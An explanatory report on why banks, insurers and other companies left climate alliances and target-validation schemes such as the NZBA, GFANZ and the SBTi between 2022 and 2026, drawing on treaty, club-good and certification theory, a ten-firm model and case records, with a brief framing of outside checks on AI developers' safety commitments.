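# Why companies leave climate alliances and target validation schemes, and what this predicts for outside checks on AI developers

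## Climate alliances, target validation and the ways companies leave

A climate alliance is a group of companies, usually competitors in one industry, that make common commitments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. A validation scheme is an outside body that checks a company's own emissions target against published criteria. Both are voluntary. Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) in April 2021. The largest validator, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), had 14,079 companies on its register in late August 2026, according to the SBTi's *Target dashboard*.

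Between 2022 and 2026, many large insurers, banks and asset managers left climate alliances, and the SBTi removed hundreds of commitments from its list. The NZBA closed in October 2025. The reasons for the departures are disputed because stricter criteria, antitrust threats from US politicians and a change of government in Washington all came within a few years. It is also unclear how much the departures changed, since some of the companies that left say they are keeping their targets.

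### Net zero, Scope 3 and financed emissions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, defines net zero as the state in which human removals of greenhouse gases from the atmosphere balance human emissions over a set period (reprinted in Open University, 2023). A company with a net-zero target normally sets a date, usually 2050, and commits to cutting its emissions as far as possible before it counts removals against the rest. The SBTi allows removals for roughly the last 10 percent of emissions, while the Climate Pledge, a looser commitment that Amazon co-founded, sets no limit on them, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*.

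A company also has to decide which emissions to count as its own. The usual accounting rules, summarised in GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. The last of Scope 3's 15 categories is investments.

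For a bank, that last category dwarfs the others. Take a bank that heats its offices (Scope 1), buys electricity for its branches (Scope 2) and lends $200 million to a power company. The power company's equity and debt together come to $2 billion, and its plants emit 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The bank's share follows from a formula in PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting & Reporting Standard for the Financial Industry*, the work of an industry-led partnership on carbon accounting:

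financed emissions = (amount outstanding ÷ company's equity plus debt) × company's emissions

The bank has provided a tenth of the company's capital, so it reports a tenth of the company's emissions, or 500,000 tonnes. The legal publisher JD Supra describes this proportional split as a way to limit double counting when several institutions finance the same activity. Financed emissions make up the largest share of a financial institution's climate impact, according to PCAF's *Financed Emissions* (2025).

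A bank does not run its client's power plants, so to bring the 500,000 tonnes down it must lend less, lend to someone else, or persuade the client to burn less fuel. A net-zero commitment that covers Scope 3 therefore affects the bank's main business, and the banks with the most fossil fuel clients have the most to lose. The figure can also change for reasons unrelated to the climate. If investors doubled the power company's total value to $4 billion, the bank would report 250,000 tonnes, even with every plant running as before. So a fall in a bank's reported financed emissions, before or after it leaves an alliance, is weak evidence that its lending has changed.

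### The structure of 2021

At the top stood Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that signed up more than 4,000 companies, cities, universities and other organisations between June 2020 and June 2021, by Race to Zero's own count. The campaign took in single companies only in exceptional cases. Normally a network or an alliance applied, and its members came in with it. Race to Zero's *Defining the “Starting Line”* set four minimum criteria for these members:

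- Pledge: the head of the organisation commits it to net zero by mid-century at the latest.
- Plan: the organisation explains its next steps and sets an interim target for the coming decade, reflecting a fair share of a 50 percent global cut in carbon dioxide by 2030.
- Proceed: it acts at once.
- Publish: it reports progress at least once a year.

These were procedural tests, and the campaign acknowledged that an organisation could meet them without being on track for net zero. Harder issues, such as full coverage of Scope 3 and limits on offsets, were covered by a separate set of "leadership practices" that members were to move toward. An Expert Peer Review Group of 8 to 12 people vetted each network, and the UN's High-level Climate Champions, the officials in charge of the campaign, made the final decision. The Champions promised to review the criteria at least once a year and to ask networks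 that fell behind to leave. An April update (Race to Zero, 2021) separated the mandatory criteria more clearly from the leadership practices and reserved the Champions' right to exclude members that clearly failed the criteria. Companies therefore joined on easy terms, but the campaign had already said it would expect more over time.

On 21 April 2021 Mark Carney, then the UN's special envoy for climate action and finance, launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ) as an umbrella over the finance industry's sector alliances. It began with more than 160 firms and $70 trillion in assets, according to UNEP's *Mark Carney, UN Race to Zero campaign, COP26 Presidency launch Net Zero* (2021), and every member alliance needed accreditation from Race to Zero. Mainstreaming Climate lists the alliances in order of arrival: asset owners such as pension funds in 2020, asset managers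 and a second investor initiative at the start of 2021, the NZBA together with GFANZ in April, and later insurers, financial service providers and investment consultants. GFANZ's *About us* later counted over 450 firms with more than $130 trillion. That sum reflects the size of the members, not money set aside for the climate, and UNEP noted that the memberships might overlap.

Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set a target for 2030 or sooner, beginning with the most carbon-intensive parts of its portfolio, according to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*. Within 36 months, it had to set targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, and power generation. It also had to publish its emissions every year. The bank in the example would have had about three years to set a target for its lending to power companies.

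Accreditation ran from Race to Zero through GFANZ to each alliance, so a change to Race to Zero's criteria could affect a bank that had never voted for it. In June 2022, Race to Zero published revised criteria for all campaign members, as Climate Action's *'Race to Zero' campaign updates criteria to raise the bar* (2022) reports. That October, GFANZ stopped requiring its alliances to partner with Race to Zero, though it still encouraged them to. GFANZ cited the need for flexibility in highly regulated industries across 50 jurisdictions, while Paddy McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance said GFANZ was giving in to Wall Street members who had reportedly threatened to quit (Binnie and Kerber, 2022, *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement*).

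The SBTi had a different job, checking companies' climate targets. A group of environmental and business organisations, including CDP, the World Resources Institute, WWF and the UN Global Compact, founded it in 2015, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Separates Climate Target Standard Setting and Validation Units to Boost Credibility*. It is now a charity that writes standards, with a subsidiary that checks targets against them (SBTi, *About us*). A company signs a letter committing it to set a target, develops the target, and submits it for validation. The first Corporate Net-Zero Standard took effect on 28 October 2021, according to the document history in SBTi (2023), so companies that promised net-zero targets before then did so without knowing the criteria. Of the 11,860 companies with validated targets in August 2026, 2,766 had net-zero targets. Many of the rest have only a nearer-term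 target, often for 2030.

### Competitors together, or one company and its checker

An alliance and a validation scheme can ask for much the same target, and a bank could use both, but in an alliance, competitors make a commitment alongside one another. Devex's *New finance alliance aims to boost net-zero commitments* reports that at the launch of GFANZ, Thomas Nides, a vice chairman of Morgan Stanley, said "there is no need to compete" in this area. He meant it as praise, but an antitrust lawyer would see rivals announcing that they will not compete as a reason to look closer. A company that submits its target to the SBTi has less antitrust exposure because it makes no promise to its rivals, though many of them may adopt the same standard.

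The alliances and the SBTi also differ in who controls the criteria. Banks wrote the target-setting guidelines that the NZBA adopted, and the heads of the member alliances ran GFANZ. Dissatisfied members could push for looser criteria or vote to dissolve the alliance. The SBTi sets its own criteria, though companies can comment on drafts and many do.

A departure also hurts the remaining members of an alliance more than it hurts other companies with validated targets. A bank that stays in an alliance after its largest rivals have left still bears the costs of the commitment, while those rivals pick up the clients it turns away. A manufacturer with a validated target loses much less when another manufacturer drops out, because its own target is still certified. The growth in validated targets is loosely consistent with this difference. Slightly more than 1,900 companies had validated net-zero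 targets when Trellis counted in 2025, and 2,766 had them by August 2026, a period in which the NZBA closed. But the SBTi's register covers the whole economy and the NZBA had only banks, so the different outcomes may be due to the kind of company involved rather than the form of the scheme.

So far, the SBTi has mainly checked whether a company's target is adequate rather than whether the company is meeting it. Version 2.0 of its net-zero standard, with validations due to begin in February 2027, shifts the emphasis toward implementation and tracking progress, according to National Law Review's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*.

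### Withdrawal, removal and closure

"Exit" covers three events that reveal different things about a company.

Withdrawal is the company's own decision. Munich Re, the world's biggest reinsurer, left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which it had helped to found. Its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said that insurers could do so little together without "material antitrust risks" that the company would do better to pursue its climate goals individually. ESG Today's *Munich Re Exits Net Zero Insurance Alliance* reports that the company restated its targets as it left, including a 29 percent cut in the emissions of its investment portfolio by the end of 2025. A withdrawal of this sort has a date and a stated reason, but the stated reason may not be the real one, since a company that finds the criteria too expensive has good cause to cite legal risk instead. The targets don't reveal the motive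 either, because a company could have kept them whether it feared a lawsuit or wanted to reach its goal without other people's rules.

Removal is the scheme's decision, and usually the calendar triggers it. Under the SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022), a company had 24 months from signing its letter to submit a target. If it failed, the SBTi marked its commitment as removed. The same mark went to companies that had withdrawn their commitments themselves and to companies that had merged or ceased to exist, so a deliberate withdrawal can hide behind it. (In August 2026 the SBTi announced finer categories for its register, in SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).)

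Even a clearly missed deadline can have several explanations. *1.5°C Targets*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, lists staff changes and restructuring among the reasons, but the most common were guidance that appeared only after the company had committed, doubts about feasibility, and trouble with Scope 3. Unilever, whose net-zero commitment the SBTi removed in March 2024, told Trellis that it still aims for net zero by 2039, using what it calls the IPCC's definition. Carrefour took its interim targets to another validator, but its net-zero commitments leave out Scope 3, according to an investor review that Trellis cites. Both companies still had targets after removal, though these may not have been as demanding as the ones the SBTi would have required.

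When an alliance closes, members that would have stayed lose their membership along with those that wanted to go, so we can learn almost nothing about any single member from a closure. The NZBA's remaining members endorsed a proposal to end it as a "member-based alliance", and it ceased operations on 3 October 2025, leaving its guidance public, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025). CIMB, a Malaysian bank on the NZBA's steering group, said it would keep updating the alliance's resources, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative only suspended its activities, early in 2025, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

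A count of exits also misses companies that stay while the membership requirements weaken. In April 2025 the NZBA issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), and its members voted to relax the requirement to align their portfolios with 1.5°C of warming. Banks could then avoid the stricter terms without leaving. A bank that left but kept its targets may have weakened its commitments less than one that stayed.

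### Three candidate causes

The most direct explanation is that companies leave because the criteria tighten. A company joins when the terms are easy to meet and leaves when complying becomes a greater burden than membership is worth. If this is right, exits should cluster around changes to the criteria and approaching deadlines, the companies with the most carbon-intensive business should leave first, and relaxing the criteria should persuade some of them to stay.

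Legal and political pressure comes from outside the scheme. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) links the NZBA's loss of members to allegations by some US lawmakers that membership breached antitrust rules. If such pressure drives exits, they should follow letters, investigations and elections, begin among companies with the most business in the United States, and affect alliances more than validation schemes. Companies would also have less reason to drop their individual targets than to leave an alliance.

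Membership may also have become less valuable. Angel Hsu, a public policy scholar at the University of North Carolina, described joining Race to Zero as "a clear stamp of the credibility" of a net-zero claim, in Climate Action's *Race to Zero strengthens and clarifies campaign criteria*. Such a stamp matters only while customers, investors or governments care about it, and it loses value as well-known members leave. Companies would then leave one after another, even where nobody had changed the criteria or threatened to sue.

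The causes of departure are hard to tell apart in the NZBA's last year. The alliance relaxed its terms in April 2025 but still closed six months later. This suggests that strict criteria were not the only cause, although many banks had already left when the terms changed and had little reason to return. ESG Dive describes an exodus that started in the United States and then spread to Canada. Either political pressure or a membership that lost value with each departure would produce that order. The causes can also interact, since tighter criteria can raise antitrust exposure. A joint promise to stop financing coal looks more like an agreement among competitors to refuse business than a joint promise to publish data does.

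### AI safety commitments

AI developers now face similar demands. A safety framework is an AI developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when its systems reach set thresholds. External validation is an outside party's check on whether a developer's safety commitments are adequate or are being kept. The climate cases are a precedent because competing companies also made voluntary promises to limit harm to other people, outsiders then asked more of them, and enough years have passed to see who stayed. How the precedent applies depends on the form of the check. A joint pledge by rival developers resembles a climate alliance because it carries the same antitrust risk and also depends on who else remains. An assessor who examines one developer at a time is closer to the SBTi.

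## Theory of what happens when voluntary schemes raise requirements

No climate alliance or validation scheme can make a company stay. When requirements get stricter, a member can comply, pretend to comply, look for easier terms elsewhere, or leave. Researchers had studied all these responses in treaties, trade associations and certification markets well before 2021. Their work gives some idea of which members leave first and when looser terms would keep them.

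### Depth and participation

The vocabulary comes from research on treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define the depth of an agreement as how far it moves members from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires a 40 percent cut in pollution is shallow if the polluters were going to cut by 38 percent anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the earlier trend.

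Downs and colleagues were arguing against scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states comply with most treaties, that punishment has little to do with it, and that lapses usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They accepted that compliance was high but objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more in orchestras that rehearse less, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, good compliance with Race to Zero's procedural criteria of 2021 would have been weak evidence of how members would respond to harder ones.

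The managerial view fits part of the climate record, because punishment would do little to prevent most of the lapses that BSR found behind missed SBTi deadlines.

Downs and colleagues model deeper agreements with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat that the other side will raise its tariffs again for some number of periods deters cheating. In their numerical example, with an interest rate of 5 percent, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods. Even a permanent punishment supports a cut of only 37.19 percent. With a deeper cut, a country gains more by cheating, even if the other side never cooperates again. The harshest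 punishment available therefore limits how deep an agreement can go.

Oil tankers are one of the real cases that Downs and colleagues discuss. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. The regulators then switched to requiring particular equipment on board. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that better information explains part of the improvement, since equipment is much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean.

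The harshest penalty a climate alliance can impose is expulsion, which is not comparable to detaining a ship in port. Expulsion hurts a company only as much as membership is worth to it, and a company that dislikes the terms can leave first. Milder penalties can also conflict with antitrust rules, which often limit how far competitors can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). An alliance of competitors that wants deeper commitments therefore needs stronger enforcement, which increases its antitrust risk. An outside validator has more freedom to penalise companies because it can delist one without its rivals taking part in the decision.

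Another way to get depth is to admit fewer members. Downs and colleagues conjecture that a regime could restrict itself to states that will seldom need to break the rules, then set and enforce a higher standard among them, which would explain why many deeply cooperative regimes are small. But they say they "do not know" whether one must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a broad community of states.

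*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), models agreements that depend on the members' own interests because no third party can enforce them. Under the usual test, as stated in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given everyone else's choice. Barrett found that such agreements improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) adds that the number of countries that can cooperate depends on the problem, and that even three can be too many for some problems while 200 is not too many for others. Full cooperation among a large number of countries holds only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

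Barrett's result follows from free riding. A country that quits a pollution treaty still benefits from the cuts that the others make. A bank outside the NZBA likewise benefits from any emissions cuts that the members bring about, and if nothing else had mattered, few banks would have joined. Many did, so membership must have offered them something that outsiders did not get.

### Membership as a shared reputation

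Economists call something a club good if members can share it without using it up and the club can keep outsiders from enjoying it. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, where the club good is a reputation. Customers, investors and officials can rarely see how a company manages its emissions, but they can see whether it belongs to a programme. To share in the programme's reputation, a company must do more than the law requires.

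When a scheme raises its standards, membership becomes more demanding, but it can also become more valuable because outsiders have more reason to trust the scheme. Whether members leave depends on whether the burden or the value grows faster. Enforcement also affects outsiders' trust. If they find out that some members broke their promises, it hurts the reputation of every member, including those that kept their word.

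In practice, some of the club's benefits also go to companies outside it. Jennifer Nash found that environmental codes in US trade associations emerged only in industries that the public saw as dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. If such a code improves the whole industry's reputation, companies that haven't adopted it benefit too. According to the abstract of *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, such free riding may cause firms to leave and eventually cause the institution to collapse.

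For a bank in 2021, the private benefit of joining an alliance was being able to tell clients and shareholders that it was a member. The shared benefits were a better reputation for banking and perhaps less regulation, which a bank would enjoy whether or not it belonged. A bank that left would therefore lose only the private benefit. The more an alliance's benefits go to the industry as a whole, the less strict the requirements its members will accept.

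### Who joins when nobody checks

Adverse selection occurs when an arrangement tends to attract the participants its organisers least want, because the organisers can't tell them apart from the rest. Health insurance that charges everyone the same premium appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A voluntary environmental programme that doesn't check its members may appeal most to heavy polluters, who have the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

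King and Lenox tested this on Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up programmes, such as one for reducing waste, but didn't specify how much waste to cut. Members assessed their own progress and reported the results once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

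The test used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They measured how dirty a facility was by the gap between its actual emissions and what they estimated was normal for its size and line of business, because a dye works and an industrial gas plant are hard to compare directly.

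In 1990, firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier parts of the industry. Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals also joined more often. All of these firms had good reason to care about the industry's reputation, so seeking cover for pollution was not the only reason to join. King and Lenox note that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members.

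Adverse selection makes it hard to tell why members stay when a voluntary scheme raises its requirements. If the scheme relies on self-assessment, they may have accepted the new rules, or they may have seen that nobody would check. If the scheme instead sends in inspectors and leaves its requirements unchanged, members that had complied only on paper would have to spend much more to comply, while the rest would spend almost nothing extra. If the members that had complied only on paper leave, the membership shrinks and its average performance rises. More exits after a scheme becomes stricter can therefore mean that members now have to follow its rules.

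As a remedy, King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" administer sanctions. They compare this with the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which could report a plant to the government regulator and in one case did so before the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and faced little competition, so the comparison makes self-regulation look somewhat better than it should. The chemical industry moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. He also says that a federal report credited his research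 with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to improve, though this is his own account of his influence.

### Choosing an easier certifier

A company that finds a checker too strict may be able to switch to a more lenient one. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice in three stages. The owner of a product or an idea picks a certifier, knowing how much each certifier favours owners over users. The certifier examines the offering and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. An endorsement from a tougher certifier is harder to get but persuades more users.

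From this they derive that the more attractive an offering is, the friendlier the certifier its owner chooses and the fewer concessions the owner makes to users. The owner of an attractive offering needs little help winning people over, so has less reason to accept a strict examination, while the owner of a doubtful one may need a tough certifier's approval.

In the case of climate targets, the company is the owner, its target is the offering, and investors and customers are the users. A company whose climate record people already trust could leave the SBTi without losing much. Carrefour's move to another validator for its interim targets is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that Carrefour found the SBTi's terms too expensive. To tell the two explanations apart, we'd have to know how much Carrefour's customers relied on the SBTi's approval, which a register of targets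 doesn't record.

In the simplest version of the model in *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), a certifier is effective if and only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Being close to users builds trust in its endorsement but may put off those who seek it. A validator that relaxes its criteria to stop companies from leaving can therefore end up with more companies but a less useful endorsement. An alliance whose members write their own criteria favors the members from the start, so its endorsement persuades outsiders less and members have less to lose by leaving.

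### Ten firms: an illustration

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how some companies' departures can lead others to leave. Real alliances are more complicated.

Ten firms, numbered *i* = 1 to 10, belong to an alliance. Membership is worth *n* to each firm, where *n* is the number of members. Firm *i*'s compliance cost is *i* × *s*, where *s* is the strictness of the criteria. Firm 1 might be a bank with hardly any fossil fuel clients, and firm 10 a bank with a great many. By the usual test, a firm leaves only if its cost exceeds *n*, so it stays if the two are equal.

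At *s* = 0.9 firm 10 pays 9 for something worth 10. Everyone else pays less, so all ten stay.

The alliance then tightens its criteria to *s* = 1.05. Firm 10's cost is now 10.5, but membership is worth only 10, so it leaves. With nine members left, membership is worth 9 and firm 9's cost is 9.45, so it leaves too. Firm 8 then faces a cost of 8.4 for a membership worth 8, and the departures continue until nobody is left. Firm 1 leaves because all the others have gone. The tightening raised its cost by only 0.15, and it would have stayed with even one other member.

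The alliance collapses completely because of how the example is built. When *k* members remain, membership is worth *k* to firm *k* and costs it *k* × *s*, so the firms all leave in turn if strictness *s* is above 1 and all stay otherwise. In a real alliance, where members differ in less regular ways, the departures might stop partway.

The next case returns *s* to 0.9, with all ten firms in the scheme, and adds a political penalty of 1.5 for firms 8, 9 and 10. The penalty could represent legal fees, or state contracts that a bank loses because of its membership.

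| Members | Firm deciding | Worth of membership | Cost including penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Firm 10 | 10 | 9.0 + 1.5 = 10.5 | Leaves |
| 9 | Firm 9 | 9 | 8.1 + 1.5 = 9.6 | Leaves |
| 8 | Firm 8 | 8 | 7.2 + 1.5 = 8.7 | Leaves |
| 7 | Firm 7 | 7 | 6.3 | Stays |

Seven firms remain. Firms 8 and 9 could have borne the penalty in an alliance of ten, so in a sense they left because firm 10 did.

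Relaxing the requirements early enough can prevent this. Suppose the alliance lowers strictness to *s* = 0.85 after the penalty arrives but before anyone has left. Firm 10 pays 8.5 + 1.5 = 10, which equals the value of membership, so it stays. Firms 9 and 8 pay 9.15 and 8.3, so they also stay, and the alliance keeps all ten members.

If the alliance makes the same relaxation after the three firms have left, none will rejoin alone. A single returning firm would bring the membership to eight, making its seat worth 8, but membership would cost 8.3 for firm 8, 9.15 for firm 9 and 10 for firm 10. All three could return together, since membership would again be worth 10, but each would want to know that the others were coming. To bring firm 8 back on its own, the alliance would have to cut strictness to about 0.81, and firms 9 and 10 would then follow. Winning the firms back therefore takes a larger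 concession than keeping them would have.

Removing the original cause works better. If the penalty disappears, firm 8 rejoins at the old strictness of 0.9, then firm 9, then firm 10. Likewise, an alliance that collapsed at 1.05 would fill up again if strictness returned to 0.9, starting with firm 1, provided the alliance had not closed.

### Signs that could separate the causes

The table sets out what we'd expect to observe if one of the three candidate causes acted alone.

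| Sign | Tighter criteria | Legal and political pressure | Lower worth of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leaves first | Companies with the highest compliance costs | Companies that face the pressure, especially those with high compliance costs | Companies with the highest compliance costs |
| Timing | After rule changes and before deadlines | After letters, lawsuits, new laws and elections | After well-known members leave or customers lose interest |
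| Effect of relaxation | Stops exits if it comes early | Stops exits if it comes early and outweighs the penalty | Stops exits if it comes early, unless it cheapens membership further |
| Leavers' own targets | Often dropped or weakened | Often kept, unless the pressure extends to them | Kept if the company has other reasons to want them |

The order in which members leave is limited evidence of why they left. In the illustration, firm 10 leaves first under both the stricter rule and the political penalty, because the penalty fell on firms whose costs were already high. If it had fallen on firms 1, 2 and 3 instead, no firm would have left, since even firm 3 would have faced a cost of 4.2 against a benefit of 10. Moderate pressure drives out only members that were already close to leaving. So even if the banks that left turn out to have had the most fossil fuel clients, politics could still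 be the cause. Comparing banks with similar lending but different amounts of US business would be more informative.

The order in which firms leave also doesn't show whether the criteria became stricter or membership lost value. Suppose each member adds only 0.85 to the worth of membership instead of 1, because clients have stopped asking about it. At a strictness of 0.9, firm 10 leaves because its cost of 9 exceeds the 8.5 that membership is now worth, and the rest follow in the same order as when the rules tightened. Only the ratio of cost to worth matters in this model, so an observer would have to know whether the rules had changed to tell the two causes apart.

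Timing is the best of the four signs when the events are far apart, but it can still mislead because one departure causes the next. Firm 8 may leave because firms 9 and 10 left, even if its exit comes months after a lawsuit and just as a new rule takes effect. The first few exits are therefore better evidence of the cause than the later ones, even though most exits come later.

The effect of relaxing requirements is the least helpful evidence for telling the causes apart. Cutting strictness to 0.85 kept all ten firms even when the cause was entirely political, so a relaxation that works doesn't prove that strict criteria were to blame. Strict criteria may still be to blame if a relaxation fails, because it may have come too late to win anyone back, as the banking alliance's perhaps did.

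What companies do with their own targets is a more useful sign of why they left. A company that left because cutting emissions was expensive saves money only if it also drops or weakens its target, whereas a company that fears only an antitrust suit can keep its target unchanged. But a company can keep a target without acting on it if nobody checks, so the target's wording matters more than whether one exists. A bank that restates "net zero by 2050" but drops its 2030 target for oil and gas lending looks more like a company escaping the costs than one escaping a lawsuit. The sign is also weaker where politicians attack individual climate targets as well as joint ones, since a company under that pressure might drop both.

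Sometimes firms leave because of two changes together, neither of which would have been enough alone. In the example of ten firms at a strictness of 0.9, all ten stay if the alliance only tightens to 0.95, or if a political attack only imposes a penalty of 0.6 on firms 8, 9 and 10. If both happen, firm 10's burden rises to 9.5 + 0.6 = 10.1 and it leaves, followed by firms 9 and 8. A campaigner could then truthfully say that the alliance would have held without the political attack, and a banker that it would have held without the new criteria.

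### What the models leave out

The ten firms are all the same size. In a real alliance, losing one giant bank may lower the value of membership more than losing ten small ones, and the giants also attract the most political attention. Each firm also weighs its cost against the current membership, without considering who will still be there next year. A firm that foresaw the whole chain of departures might leave on the first day. Exits would then cluster right after one event, which would look more decisive than it was.

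The illustration assumes that members comply honestly. If nobody checked, firm 10 could stay in the alliance at a strictness of 1.05 without doing the required work, as some Responsible Care members may have done. The alliance would keep all ten members but achieve less.

The worth of membership also stays the same here however strict the criteria are, which contradicts both club theory and Lerner and Tirole. At the other extreme, worth might rise in exact proportion to strictness, making membership worth *n* × *s*. Firm 10's cost and benefit would then both be 10 × *s*, so it would stay at any level of strictness. Climate schemes presumably fall between these extremes, and the effect of strictness on worth may differ between a bank whose clients barely notice its membership and a consumer brand that advertises its validated target.

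Finally, the illustration covers only firms that leave because membership demands more than it is worth to them. Others may leave because the criteria ask too little. A company that has cut its emissions sharply gains nothing from sharing a label with laggards, and its reputation may suffer if outsiders judge all members by the worst. King and Lenox looked for this among the firms that left Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 and found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to protect their names. But Responsible Care came with membership of the trade association, so a clean firm that quit would also have lost its say in the industry's lobbying. A climate alliance does less for its members besides lending its name, so a company should lose less by leaving in protest. Companies that did this would leave after the alliance relaxed its requirements, and their own targets would be stricter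 than the alliance's.

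## Case records of Race to Zero and Climate Action 100+

In two cases, the rules clearly changed before members left or threatened to leave. Race to Zero tightened its criteria in June 2022, and by September three large US banks were reportedly threatening to leave GFANZ. Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses the world's largest emitters to cut emissions, announced stricter terms in June 2023, and several of its biggest US members had left by February 2024.

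### The June 2022 criteria

Race to Zero developed its new criteria in a five-month process involving more than 200 experts, according to Reclaim Finance's *Strengthened Race to Zero criteria require GFANZ to support fossil fuels phase-out* (2022). The criteria applied to new applicants from 15 June 2022, and existing members had until 15 June 2023 to comply. Under Race to Zero's *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022), members making the net-zero pledge also had to recognise that it requires "phasing down and out all unabated fossil fuels". Fossil fuels are unabated when nobody captures the carbon dioxide from burning them. Reclaim Finance noted that the previous criteria had not mentioned fossil fuels.

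Members also had to publish a transition plan within 12 months and align their lobbying with the goal. Financial institutions had to cover all the emissions they financed or insured. The campaign was developing a way to remove members that persistently failed to comply.

The most disputed wording was in a separate document, Race to Zero's *Interpretation Guide* (2022), in which the campaign's expert group explained how it would read the criteria. Members had to restrict the development and financing of new fossil fuel assets in line with suitable climate scenarios, and in every scenario this meant "no new coal projects". The experts set no single date for all members to stop financing fossil fuels, and they allowed loans to companies with coal plants if the money would help to close the plants sooner.

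It was unclear whether the coal sentence was binding. The experts called their interpretations "rules of thumb". Remco Fischer of UNEP FI, the UN body that convened the NZBA, told the finance publication Capital Monitor in August 2022 that only the official criteria, which did not mention coal, set minimum requirements. He didn't expect the alliances he worked with to change their core commitments, because their rules already covered much of the new material, at least implicitly.

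GFANZ's leaders treated the sentence as a rule. In *Statement on “No New Coal”* (8 August 2022), Bloomberg, Carney and Schapiro wrote that members of the financial alliances "must identify and end" any support for new coal activities, and that their compliance would be assessed by June 2023. Capital Monitor looked at the coal policies of 249 of the largest GFANZ members and found that 160 had at least one restriction on coal, but only 62 restricted business with companies developing new mines or plants. On the leaders' reading, about three-quarters would have needed a new policy within a year.

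### From the threats to GFANZ's separation

Two days after the leaders' statement, 19 Republican state attorneys general wrote to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. They suggested the company was failing in its duties to state pension funds and described its move away from fossil fuels under GFANZ as a threat to energy security.

By 14 September the GFANZ leaders had rewritten their statement. The version on GFANZ's website replaces "must" with "should" and omits the sentence about assessing compliance. According to a later Capital Monitor article, the change followed legal advice to Race to Zero that its June wording might breach competition law.

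A week after the rewrite, on 21 September, news outlets reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were threatening to leave GFANZ. According to Sierra Club's (2022) summary of the reports, the banks worried that the criteria on new fossil fuel projects would expose them to legal challenges from politicians aligned with the industry. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and JPMorgan and Bank of America declined to comment to Capital Monitor.

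Race to Zero also reworded its guide that September. The law firm Linklaters quotes the new text in *GFANZ and UN Race to Zero announce transition plan guidance* (2022). The campaign had removed "No new coal projects" and added a sentence acknowledging that credible scenarios differ in some details. Each member would now "independently undertake an approach" based on the best available science and consistent with its legal obligations. American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions* quotes the campaign as saying that members had to "independently find their own route".

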